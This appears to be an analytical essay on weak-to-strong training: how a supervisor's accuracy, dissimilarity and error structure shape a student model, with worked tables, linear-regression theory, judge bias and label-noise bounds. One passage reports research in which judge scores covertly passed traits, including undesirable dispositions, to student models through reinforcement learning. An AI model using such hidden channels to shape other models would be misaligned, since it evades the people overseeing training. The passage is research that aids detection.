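Xue et al. and Dong et al. measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a student relies on two features, A and B, and has three possible supervisors.

| Supervisor's features | Student's features that the supervisor lacks | Share of the supervisor's features that the student has |
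|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | 100% |
| A, B, C and D | None | 50% |
| C and D | All | 0% |

By either measure, a supervisor with all four features is at least as good as one with only A and B. But Xue and colleagues would expect the supervisor with only C and D to be the worst, while Dong and colleagues would expect it to be the best.

Which is right depends on whether C and D are enough to do the task. Dong and colleagues assume that they are, and give the example of identifying a car's make, which one model could do from the logo and another from the car's design. The supervisor's mistakes then come mainly from noise in the labels it learned from. Because those mistakes depend on features that the student doesn't use, they act like random noise for the student and largely average out. But if the supervisor can't do the task well without A and B, lacking them will cause systematic errors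 in its labels, and the student will learn some of those errors.

Dong and colleagues also ran a simulation that varied dissimilarity while changing little else, which is hard to do with real language models. The student had 100 features and the supervisor had 200, and the researchers varied how many they shared. The supervisor's error should have stayed about the same, since in this setting it depends mainly on how many features the supervisor has and how many labels it learned from. With 10 shared features, the student could beat both its supervisor and a copy of itself trained on the supervisor's clean labels. With 90, it still beat the supervisor but not the copy. When the researchers reduced the noise in the clean labels enough that it no longer caused most of the supervisor's error, the student sometimes failed to beat even its supervisor.

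## How much accuracy a given difference is worth

A less accurate supervisor can produce a better student only if its difference from the student makes up for the accuracy it lacks. Goel and colleagues' results show how often a trained student is right in each of the four groups of questions, which is enough to estimate roughly how large that difference has to be. The estimate is an illustration, not a published result, and assumes these rates stay the same when the supervisor changes.

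### Counting correct answers

The supervisor's accuracy is $a$, and the elicited student's accuracy is $s$. The overlap $b$ is the share of questions that both get right. The rates below are averages over the 12 pairs of models.

| Who is right | Share of questions | Trained student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $b$ | $c$ = 0.972 |
| Only the elicited student | $s-b$ | $r$ = 0.719 (retention) |
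| Only the supervisor | $a-b$ | $t$ = 0.422 (uptake) |
| Neither | $1-s-a+b$ | $f$ = 0.122 |

Multiplying each share by its rate and adding up gives the student's expected final accuracy:

$$F = c\,b + r(s-b) + t(a-b) + f(1-s-a+b)$$

Collecting the terms in $a$ and $b$ gives

$$F = f + (r-f)\,s + (t-f)\,a - (r+t-c-f)\,b$$

If the overlap stays the same, one more point of supervisor accuracy adds $t-f$, or about 0.30 points, to the student's final accuracy. If the supervisor's accuracy stays the same, one point less overlap adds $r+t-c-f$, or about 0.05 points. Overlap therefore has to fall by about six points to make up for losing one point of supervisor accuracy.

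Less overlap is worth so little because losses on some questions mostly offset the gains on others. Suppose a supervisor becomes wrong on one question that the student knows and right on one that the student doesn't know, so its accuracy is unchanged. On the question the student knows, the chance that the trained student is right falls from 0.972 to 0.719, a loss of 0.253. On the other question, it rises from 0.122 to 0.422, a gain of 0.300, so the net gain is only 0.047.

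A correct label is worth about 0.25 of a correct answer on questions the student would have got right anyway, and about 0.30 on questions it would have got wrong. Correct labels matter even on questions the student knows, because a wrong label can teach it a wrong answer. If a less similar supervisor mislabels 100 of the known questions that the original supervisor labeled correctly, it must correctly label about 84 more of the questions the student doesn't know to make up the loss. It must therefore be nearly as accurate as the supervisor it replaces, which rules out one that differs only because its labels are noisier.

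### Two supervisors compared

Suppose an elicited student gets 860 of 1,000 questions right. Supervisor A is more accurate, and supervisor B is less similar to the student.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 800 | 770 |
| Both right | 775 | 710 |
| Only the elicited student right | 85 | 150 |
| Only the supervisor right | 25 | 60 |
| Neither right | 115 | 80 |
| Error consistency | 0.61 | 0.31 |
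| Supervisor or elicited student right | 885 | 920 |
| Trained student right (estimate) | 839 | 833 |

B answers more than twice as many questions correctly as A among those the elicited student gets wrong, yet it trains a slightly worse student. Compared with the elicited student, the student trained by B gains about 35 correct answers and loses about 62, while the student trained by A gains about 25 and loses about 46. B's extra correct answers help its student gain roughly 10 more, but its extra mistakes on questions the elicited student got right make its student lose roughly 16 more.

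The same rates show how much less accurate than A B could be and still match it. If B's error consistency with the student stayed at 0.31, B would have to be right on about 792 questions. A difference of 0.30 in error consistency, which is large, would therefore make up for only about 0.8 points of supervisor accuracy, whereas B is 3 points less accurate than A.

Both students end up below the elicited student's 860. A developer with enough clean labels to train that student well would do better to train on them than on either supervisor's labels alone. The comparison between A and B matters when there are too few clean labels for this, but then the developer can only estimate $s$ and $b$ roughly.

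### The most a supervisor can add

The 920 questions that either B or the elicited student gets right are the most that the two could answer between them. Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, give a simple limit on this number. Their method trains language models together, and when one model fails a problem that another has solved, it tries again with a hint from the successful solution. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both are right on a share $p_{12}$ of questions, then at least one is right on

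$$p_1 + p_2 - p_{12}$$

Let $p_2$ be the higher accuracy. The gain over the better model is then $p_1 - p_{12}$, the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right. This share cannot exceed the weaker model's accuracy, $p_1$, or the better model's error rate, $1-p_2$.

For an accurate student, the error rate is usually the tighter limit on how much a supervisor can help. The elicited student in the example fails 140 questions, so no supervisor can raise its accuracy by more than 14 points, however different the supervisor is. For a student with 95% accuracy, the maximum gain would be 5 points. Dissimilar supervisors can therefore add less on the same test as students improve.

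This limit also restricts how much accuracy a developer should give up. Even a supervisor that is right on all 140 questions that the student fails would, at the average rates, need to be right on 639 of the other 860 to match A, or 779 in total. A supervisor with 77% accuracy therefore could not match A, even with the lowest possible overlap.

Real pairs of models usually fall far short of the limit. Mishra and colleagues tested two pairs of small language models on four benchmarks of math and science questions. Before joint training, counting a question as solved if either model got it right added between 0.8 and 2.5 points to the better model's score, with one attempt per model. Joint training, which also rewarded the models for solving problems in different ways, raised this gain to between 2.4 and 7.8 points. The 6 points that B adds in the example are therefore high for two models not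 trained to complement each other.

These combined scores assume that someone can always pick the correct answer. A developer who keeps several models and compares their answers may get fairly close to these scores. On competition mathematics, a majority vote among three jointly trained models scored 81.2%, compared with 78.5% for the best single model and 82.6% with perfect selection. Training a student on another model's labels combines their abilities much less reliably, because the labels don't directly show which of them are wrong. B's higher combined score could therefore make it the better partner for answering questions together, even though A is the better supervisor.

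### How much the result depends on the rates

B would produce the better student if uptake were above about 0.59 with both supervisors and the other rates stayed the same. The highest uptake Goel and colleagues measured for any pair on test questions was 0.50.

Uptake averaged 0.59 on the training questions, but retention was only 0.56. With these rates, A wins by about 10 questions instead of 6. The exchange rate hardly changes. One point of accuracy is worth 6.2 points of overlap, compared with 6.4 on the test questions. B would benefit from a student that learns more of the supervisor's correct answers without copying more of its mistakes.

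*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared distilled students with control models, including some trained to match a teacher that gave every answer the same probability. The controls give a baseline for how much a student would agree with the real teacher without learning from it. Where distillation clearly made students more like their teachers, agreement often rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. The gap grew when training gave the teacher more weight. However, the controls had probably learned most of the teacher's correct answers from the true labels, which left less room for agreement on those to rise. The result suggests that higher uptake may come with lower retention, but the paper didn't measure either one.

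An accurate enough teacher can be worth using even if the student copies more of its mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small models to identify which sprays of particles in a collider came from a top quark. In all 30 combinations of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. But it avoided many more false alarms than it picked up, and students generally gained more from stronger teachers. This fits the estimate that accuracy counts for more than difference. However, the students also learned from true labels, which probably limited the harm from copying, and the experiment didn't test whether dissimilar teachers were better.

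Burns and colleagues found that students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes with the confidence loss than with ordinary fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues also used the confidence loss, so retention would probably be lower without it. If retention fell below about 0.67 and the other rates stayed the same, less overlap would make the student worse even if the supervisors were equally accurate.

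The exchange rate also varies between pairs of models. Across the 12 pairs, the reduction in overlap that offsets a one-point loss of accuracy ranges from about 4.5 to 21 points. Less overlap helped in every pair, though very little in some. If A and B share the same rates, A wins the example by 4 to 7 questions, whichever pair's figures are used.

The weakest assumption is that A and B share the same rates. B makes different mistakes from A, and the student may find them easier or harder to copy. Li and Cai prove a related result for a simplified linear student. Even if a developer knew how large each supervisor's errors were and how those errors correlated with one another, the student's error could lie anywhere between its error with clean labels and that error plus the supervisor's entire squared error. Counts of right and wrong answers contain less information, so they can't determine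 the four rates either.

Small changes in the rates can reverse the result. For each of B's rates, the last column below gives the value at which B would tie with A if nothing else changed.

| Rate | Average | Range over the 12 pairs | Needed for B to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.972 | 0.965 to 0.976 | 0.980 |
| Retention | 0.719 | 0.679 to 0.772 | 0.759 |
| Uptake | 0.422 | 0.349 to 0.502 | 0.521 |
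| Neither right | 0.122 | 0.107 to 0.138 | 0.196 |

Only the required retention is within the range that Goel and colleagues measured, so B's best chance is that its mistakes are harder to copy than A's. The supervisors can also differ in several rates at once. Goel and colleagues' Qwen student had slightly higher retention and uptake when the 3-billion-parameter Llama supervised it than when the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did. If A had the Gemma rates and B had the Llama rates, B would win by about one question.

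A lead of six questions in 1,000, or 0.6 points, is also smaller than the formula's error, because the formula overestimates the students' average accuracy by 1.4 points. Part of that error would presumably affect both supervisors equally and cancel out, but nobody has measured how much. To choose between two supervisors this close, a developer would need measured rates for each, and the rate for questions that both models get right would have to be accurate to within a percentage point.

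## Which of a supervisor's errors the student copies

B's best chance of training a better student than A was that its mistakes might be harder to copy. Theoretical work on weak-to-strong training explains when that happens. Most of it studies regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a price, and its error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. In this setting, a supervisor with two and a half times another's error can provably train a better student.

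### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student improves on its supervisor by at least its misfit, measured here as the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. The proof needs three conditions:

- Training finds the available function that best matches the supervisor's labels in squared error, over all the inputs the student could meet.
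- The functions available to the student form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also available. This is true when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer.
- The true function is in that set, so the student could learn the task perfectly from unlimited clean labels.

Write $f$ for the true function, $g$ for the supervisor and $s$ for the trained student, and let $\|a-b\|^2$ be the average squared difference between two functions. Then

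$$\underbrace{\|s-f\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} \le \underbrace{\|g-f\|^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} - \underbrace{\|s-g\|^2}_{\text{misfit}}$$

The argument treats each function as a point, with $\|a-b\|$ as the distance between two points. The student's functions fill a convex region that contains $f$ but may not contain the supervisor $g$. Training moves the student to $s$, the point in the region nearest to $g$. Because the region is convex, the straight line from $s$ to $f$ stays inside it. If the angle at $s$ between the lines to $g$ and $f$ were less than 90 degrees, a small step from $s$ towards $f$ would bring the student closer to $g$. But $s$ is already the nearest point, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from $g$ to $f$ is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality.

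The same steps work in algebra. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ to $f$ changes the squared distance to $g$ by

$$2t\,\langle s-g,\ f-s\rangle + t^2\|f-s\|^2$$

where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the average product of two functions. This change cannot be negative, however small $t$ is, so $\langle s-g, f-s\rangle$ cannot be negative either. Expanding $\|g-f\|^2$ gives $\|s-f\|^2 + \|s-g\|^2 + 2\langle s-g, f-s\rangle$, and dropping the last term leaves the result.

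In simulations and on three datasets of molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit. They also tried choosing between supervisors by training a student on each one and keeping the student with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and its misfit. On one dataset with eight supervisors, the smallest difference was 0.90, and that student did have the lowest error, 1.07. All eight students had errors 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the inequality allows, presumably because the true function was not quite in the student's set and training data were limited. The rule has little practical use, because it requires a trained student for each candidate supervisor and clean labels to measure the supervisors' errors, and a developer who had both could test the students directly.

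A large misfit does not show that a supervisor is good, either. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 9 and its student a misfit of 5, while another has an error of 1.1 and its student a misfit of 1. The inequality guarantees a larger gain with the worse supervisor, but it caps that student's error at 4, compared with 0.1 for the other.

If the third condition fails, misfit can measure how much worse the student is than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that the supervisor could represent the task well and the student could not. The supervisor's labels were then nearly correct, and the student's error exceeded the supervisor's by about the misfit. Disagreement after training can therefore mean that the student did not copy the supervisor's errors or that it failed to learn from the supervisor's correct labels.

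### Inherited and filtered error

Li and Cai use a more specific model of the student to compare supervisors directly. Their simplest student fits a linear function of fixed features by least squares. Its available functions form a flat subspace, so the angle in the geometric argument is exactly 90 degrees, and any supervisor's error splits into two parts. The student can represent one part and inherits all of it. The other part is uncorrelated with everything the student can represent, and the student filters it out. With unlimited labels,

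$$\begin{aligned}\text{supervisor's error} &= \text{inherited} + \text{filtered}\\ \text{student's error} &= \text{floor} + \text{inherited}\end{aligned}$$

The floor is the error the student would have with unlimited clean labels. It is the same for every supervisor, so which supervisor is better depends only on the error the student inherits.

In an invented example, large houses are worth 3 units more than average and small ones 3 units less. Half the houses of each size have red doors and half blue, but door colour doesn't affect the price. The student can only learn an effect of size. Supervisor A exaggerates that effect by 1 unit. Supervisor B exaggerates it by only half a unit, but also adds 1.5 units for a red door and subtracts 1.5 for a blue one.

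| House | True value | A's label | B's label | A's student | B's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, red door | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Large, blue door | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Small, red door | −3 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −3.5 |
| Small, blue door | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The student gives all large houses the same value, so the closest it can get to B's labels is their average, (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5, in which B's mistakes about doors cancel out. Of B's error of 2.5, the student inherits 0.25 and filters out 2.25, whereas it inherits all of A's error of 1.0. Although B is much less accurate than A, a student trained on B's labels has a quarter of the error of one trained on A's.

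B's advantage depends on door colour being unrelated to size. If two-thirds of large houses had red doors and two-thirds of small houses had blue ones, B's average label for a large house would be (2 × 5 + 2) / 3 = 4, and its student would be no better than A's. If colour and size were more closely related than that, A would be the better supervisor. So an error that comes from a feature the student lacks averages out only if the error is unrelated to the features the student uses.

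Filtering also takes data. With $n$ labelled houses chosen at random, the mistakes about doors don't cancel exactly, and the expected error of B's student is 0.25 + 2.25/$n$. This equals the error of A's student at three houses and is lower with more. A student that fits many features needs far more labels. With 1,000 features, the standard least-squares formula gives about 4,000 labels before B's student matches A's, if the filtered part behaves like random noise. Li and Cai prove a similar result for students trained with a penalty on large weights. Their bound on the extra error from limited labels grows with the number of features the student effectively uses and with the size of the part of the labels it cannot fit.

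However, more labels aren't always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a student and supervisor with identical features, so the student can represent all of the supervisor's errors. The student can still beat its supervisor, but only if the number of labels falls within certain limits. With too few labels, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it also learns the supervisor's errors. Extra labels therefore help a student average out errors it cannot represent, but they also make it more likely to copy the rest.

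### Ranking supervisors by their own errors

If the student in the example could also learn an effect of door colour, it would copy both supervisors exactly. Its error would be 1.0 with A and 2.5 with B, so A would become the better choice, although neither supervisor had changed. Judging how useful a supervisor is therefore requires knowing what the student can learn as well as how accurate the supervisor is.

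Knowing the size and correlation of the supervisors' errors isn't enough to determine which errors the student will copy, a limitation that also applies to the estimate for A and B. We also need to know how much of each error the student can represent. Working that out requires some knowledge of the correct answers, which unlabelled data alone generally can't provide.

The same problem arises when a developer trains one student on a weighted average of several supervisors' labels. The usual approach gives more weight to supervisors with smaller errors. Li and Cai prove that the resulting student's excess risk, which is its error above the lowest achievable error, can be arbitrarily larger than that of a student trained with the best weights.

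The proof uses two supervisors with unrelated errors. As illustrative numbers, suppose the first has an inherited error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 100, while the second has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 0.01. To make the averaged labels as accurate as possible, a developer would give the first supervisor only about 1% of the weight because it is noisier overall, and the student's excess error would be 0.98. The best weights for the student put 99% on the first supervisor and reduce the excess error to 0.0099, about 99 times lower. More extreme numbers would make this ratio arbitrarily large. The absolute difference in this example is still below 1, so a large ratio can come from a modest loss of accuracy. The example also assumes plenty of labels, since the student has to average out an error of 100.

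Averaging labels from dissimilar supervisors can also improve the labels without improving the student. Suppose two supervisors both exaggerate the effect of size by 1 unit, but one overvalues red doors by 1 unit and undervalues blue ones, while the other does the opposite. Each has an error of 2, and averaging their labels reduces it to 1. But the student would have filtered out the mistakes about doors without the averaging, so its error is 1 whether it learns from one supervisor or both. A developer who saw the labels improve might wrongly expect a better student.

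These are worst cases, and accuracy can still be a useful guide. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. A likely reason is that the student inherits a similar share of each supervisor's error when errors are evenly spread, while that share can vary a lot when errors are concentrated in particular directions. Li and Cai constructed these supervisors themselves and leave open how far accuracy and value diverge for real models.

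### Features the two models do not share

The split between inherited and filtered error also connects the results of Dong and colleagues with those of Xue and colleagues. According to Li and Cai, the student in both analyses inherits the supervisor's error on the features the two share and weakens it on other features. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, that error comes mainly from noise in the supervisor's own training data. In the example, only B uses door colour, so noise in B's estimate of that feature's effect is relatively harmless.

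The student does inherit errors that arise because the supervisor lacks a feature the student uses. Suppose a third supervisor, C, ignores size and values houses only by door color, adding 1.5 for red and subtracting 1.5 for blue. Its labels average 0 for both large and small houses, so its student learns that size has no effect. C's error is 11.25. The student filters out 2.25 of this and inherits the other 9. C shares fewer features with the student than B does, but its student's error is 36 times as large. This fits the finding by Xue and colleagues that students do worse when the supervisor's representation lacks more of the information the students rely on.

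In this theory, a useful dissimilar supervisor can therefore learn the parts of the task that the student can learn, and most of its mistakes come from features the student doesn't use. An overall similarity score can't separate these two conditions. Both B and C differ from the student, but only B can teach it the effect of size.

### How far the theory reaches

The exact split applies to students that are linear in their features and trained with squared loss, using the same settings for every supervisor. Fine-tuning a whole language model breaks these assumptions because the features change during training. Tuning the learning rate or stopping time separately for each supervisor breaks them too. Charikar and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover classification, although later work extended it beyond squared loss. Experiments by Charikar and colleagues with non-convex sets gave qualitatively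 similar results.

In large models, which errors the student copies may also depend less on what it can represent than on what it learns quickly, because a modern language model could probably represent almost any pattern of mistakes on its training questions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each example. Trained this way, a model learns strong patterns in the data first, and its response to weak ones barely changes. A student can therefore filter out some errors it could represent, but it copies more of them the longer it trains. In the paper's analysis of weak-to-strong training, the student removes noise that the supervisor picked up during its own training and moves towards what the supervisor would have learned without it. This doesn't correct mistakes that come from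 the supervisor's features being inadequate for the task.

With some training methods, inaccurate labels can produce a more accurate student than correct labels do. Li and Cai give an example in which the true value is 1 and a penalty on large weights makes the student predict half of whatever value its labels give. Correct labels produce a prediction of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25. A supervisor that gives the value as 2 produces a prediction of 1, which is exactly right, because its error cancels the effect of the penalty. A developer could get the same benefit by changing the penalty, so this is a weak reason to choose such a supervisor.

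When a student is fitted by plain least squares, its error can't fall below a floor set by the patterns it can't represent, so the best a supervisor can do is pass on none of its own errors. For example, if door colour affected house prices, a student that used only size could never learn this from its supervisor.

Li and Cai show that when clean labels are scarce, combining them with supervisors can beat any method that uses only the clean labels, if the supervisors capture most of the task and the student would otherwise have many features to fit. But this only helps the student approach its error floor sooner.

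This leaves the uptake that Goel and colleagues measured largely unexplained. Some of it may be due to chance or the limited number of clean labels, but filtering cannot explain how a student would learn something new from its supervisor. A student flexible enough to do that can presumably also learn more of the supervisor's mistakes, as the house-price student would if it could use door colour.

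### Errors in a judge's scores

A supervisor that grades answers instead of writing labels can err by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. These errors seem to depend on how similar the supervisor is to the model that wrote the answer. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

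The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges, after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. It tended to be higher with smaller judges. Goel and colleagues measured similarity from how the models answered, so the correlation isn't limited to judges marking models from their own family. A natural explanation is that a judge can't spot a mistake it would make itself, but the researchers did not establish causation.

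When a developer uses a judge to compare models, higher marks for similar models directly affect the comparison. In training, their effect depends on how the student learns from the scores. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the student writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. If a judge gave every answer from a similar student the same extra marks, those marks would cancel out. A judge does harm when it scores the student's wrong answers above its right ones.

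Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and a student answers 12 five times and 14 three times. A judge that makes the same mistake and treats 14 as correct will approve the three wrong answers and reject the five right ones, so training will push the student towards 14. A judge that treats 20 as correct will reject all eight answers, and because their scores are equal, the student will learn nothing from the question. As with inherited and filtered error, the effect depends on whether the judge's mistake coincides with something the student might do. Goel and colleagues did not train students on their judges' scores, so this is an inference from how GRPO works.

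Scores can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had judges with a preference for a particular animal score lists of invented words or numbers written by small language models (the students). The lists did not name the animals, and the students never saw anything the judges wrote. Training with GRPO still shifted students towards the judge's preference in 17 of 46 usable versions of the experiment, after correction for the number of tests. The shifts were usually small, but in similar experiments scores also passed on undesirable dispositions, such as a liking for rude or harsh answers.

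In the main experiment, each judge shared its student's base model. When Kim and Choi used judges from the other model family, they detected no transfer of the trait, though they could have missed a small effect. Those judges' scores did reflect the preference and did change the students, but the judges favoured different pieces of text. Model family may not be the deciding factor, because transfer also went undetected with judges that had acquired the same preference from different training data. The students had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a judge from another family would give larger students the same protection.

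## Telling useful difference from random noise

Random mistakes make a supervisor look less similar to its student, and can even make it seem to have more knowledge that the student lacks. In the earlier example, supervisor A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the student gets 860 right, and they share 775 correct answers. Suppose the questions have two options and a software fault flips 10% of A's answers at random.

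Both models originally got the same 115 questions wrong. The flips correct about 11.5 of A's answers to these and spoil about 2.5 of the 25 answers that only A got right. The number of questions that only A, the supervisor, gets right therefore rises from 25 to 34, although A has learned nothing, and more flips raise it further.

| Answers flipped | Supervisor right | Only the supervisor right | Supervisor or student right | Error consistency |
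|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 25 | 885 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 740 | 34 | 894 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 620 | 52 | 912 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 500 | 70 | 930 | 0.00 |

The last row is the same as tossing a coin. The coin is right on 70 of the questions that the student fails, compared with 60 for supervisor B, the less similar supervisor in the earlier comparison. Comparing only equally accurate supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because flipping 12.5% of the answers from a supervisor with 90% accuracy lowers its accuracy to 80% and makes it look more different from the student than it really is.

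If 10% of A's answers were flipped at random, the student would get about 15 fewer answers right, based on the average rates used to calculate the exchange rate between accuracy and overlap. But those rates come from supervisors whose mistakes follow patterns. Random flips are harder for the student to copy, so the loss would probably be smaller if it had enough labels.

### What random flips cost

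The classical analysis is by Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their learner picks, from a finite list of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Each label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped, which is below one half and doesn't depend on the question. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of questions disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is correct, or when the rule is right and the label is flipped. This happens at a rate of

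$$d(1-e) + (1-d)e = e + d(1-2e)$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$, so it disagrees at rate $e$. Flips therefore narrow the gap in disagreement between a wrong rule and the correct one from $d$ to $d(1-2e)$, but they don't reverse it. For a rule that is wrong on 10% of questions, the gap is 10 points with clean labels, 6 points with 20% of labels flipped, and 2 points with 40% flipped. As Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, random flips preserve the expected ordering of the rules, so picking the rule that fits best still works.

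It takes more labels, however. Chance variation in the measured disagreement shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many. Random flips at rate $e$ therefore reduce the effective number of labels by a factor of

$$(1-2e)^2$$

This factor is 0.64 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.36 at 20% and 0.04 at 40%, so at 40%, 10,000 labels are worth about 400 clean ones. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a version of the bound with the same factor, where the number of labels needed also grows with the flexibility of the set of rules. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even a quantum computer learning from such examples would face this factor in the worst case, so a better algorithm can't generally avoid it.

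Randomly flipping 10% of supervisor A's answers would leave the student with the equivalent of 64% as many labels. With enough of these noisy labels, the student would still learn roughly what it would have learned from A's original labels, including any of A's systematic mistakes that it can learn.

Deliberate errors are much more harmful than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a result showing that if an adversary controls, say, 5% of the training examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 5%. When labels are flipped at random, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the correct rule, given enough labels. An AI supervisor's mistakes are neither random nor deliberately harmful, so neither result gives a direct estimate of the damage they do.

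### Equal error rates, different students

Burns and colleagues found that simple classifiers did far better with randomly flipped labels than with an equal number of mistakes they could copy. In a third version, they combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the student's features. Students trained on these labels came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, having averaged out the random mistakes but not the systematic ones.

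The team also tried to improve students by adding random noise to weak supervisors' labels. The students copied their supervisors less closely, especially early in training, but were no more accurate in the end. The experiment was preliminary and not carefully tuned, but it is the most direct test of whether making a supervisor less similar through noise alone helps.

For several language tasks, Burns and colleagues then made sets of labels that all had the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They started from correct labels and flipped a different selection each time:

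- random questions
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the questions on which the elicited student was least confident
- the questions on which the elicited student was most confidently correct

The students' results varied widely. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on a real supervisor's labels often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students learned the mistakes much faster, presumably because length is an easy pattern to learn.

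In the most extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, so a student could copy it without understanding the question. Students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence loss, which lets a student keep some of its own answers, raised this to only 4.6%, compared with about 80% normally.

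Burns and colleagues warn that random errors are very unlike the errors people make. Good results are easy to get with randomly flipped labels, but this is weak evidence of how a student would respond to human labels. Burns and colleagues also expect future models to represent human behaviour well, which could make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Experiments that simulate a weak supervisor by flipping labels will therefore tend to give results that are too optimistic.

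In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared a real AI supervisor's errors with random ones in medical imaging. They used BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, to label images without training it on the task. They then trained small image classifiers on these labels together with 10 to 1,000 expert labels (at least 50 for the X-rays). For other classifiers, they replaced BiomedCLIP's labels with expert labels randomly corrupted to the same error rate. The scores below are AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

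| Task | Error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph-node images, 2 classes | 27.2% | 0.841 to 0.854 | 0.938 to 0.958 |
| Skin lesions, 8 diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.592 to 0.738 | 0.782 to 0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28.3% | 0.619 to 0.627 | 0.575 to 0.600 |

On the first two tasks, random errors did much less harm than BiomedCLIP's. The lymph-node results allow a rough check of the cost formula. The student trained on 50,000 randomly corrupted labels and 10 expert ones scored 0.946. Students trained only on expert labels scored 0.936 with 1,000 labels and 0.970 with 5,000, so the noisy labels were worth between 1,000 and 5,000 clean ones. The formula gives about 10,400. Xu and colleagues' estimate, based on how much information each label carries, is about 7,800. Both are too high here, possibly because a large network can memorise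 individual wrong labels. The formula is better for judging how quickly the cost rises than for converting noisy labels into clean ones.

The chest X-ray result went the other way because most of the conditions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 of the 20 marked as having it, but also wrongly marks about 277 patients who don't. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, and the researchers applied that judgement to all 15 labels. The resulting labels were crude, but they tended to mark the right patients. With 100 expert labels, students scored 0.799 on fluid in the lungs with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.592 with random errors. So a developer can't assume that random errors are the less harmful kind when one answer is much rarer than the other.

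### Tests for a real supervisor

A developer usually sees only that two models disagree. Four tests can help show whether noise is responsible.

A developer can have the supervisor label the questions again, using new random seeds or paraphrased questions. After the 10% flips in the example, only the supervisor was right on 34 questions. A had originally answered about 22.5 of these correctly, and the other 11.5 were wrong answers that a flip happened to correct. If A labelled them again with new flips, it would be right on about 20 of the 22.5 but only about one of the 11.5. A majority vote over three rounds would cut the flip rate from 10% to 2.8% and raise the supervisor's accuracy from 74% to about 78%.

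Averaging a teacher's answers also helps the student. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) shows that in linear distillation, random variation in the teacher's answers adds to the student's expected error in proportion to its variance. Averaging $k$ answers to each question divides that variance by $k$, but doesn't change the error that comes from the teacher being wrong on average.

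If the supervisor always gives its most likely answer, changing the random seed won't change that answer, so a developer would need to paraphrase the question instead. Answers that change with the wording can still carry useful information. If a supervisor answers a question correctly on 70% of paraphrases, a majority vote across them can recover the correct answer. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a supervisor can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

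**Retraining the supervisor on different data can help separate knowledge from noise.** Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of predictions changed when they fine-tuned a model on the other random half of the training data (they also give a figure of 11%). Two copies of a model with 86% accuracy that disagree on 10% of questions have an error consistency of about 0.58. In the example, supervisor A disagrees with the student on 11% of questions and has an error consistency of 0.61, so it is about as similar to the student as a retrained copy of the student. Differences of that size may reflect which examples each model saw. Correct answers are better evidence of knowledge when several retrained copies of the supervisor share them.

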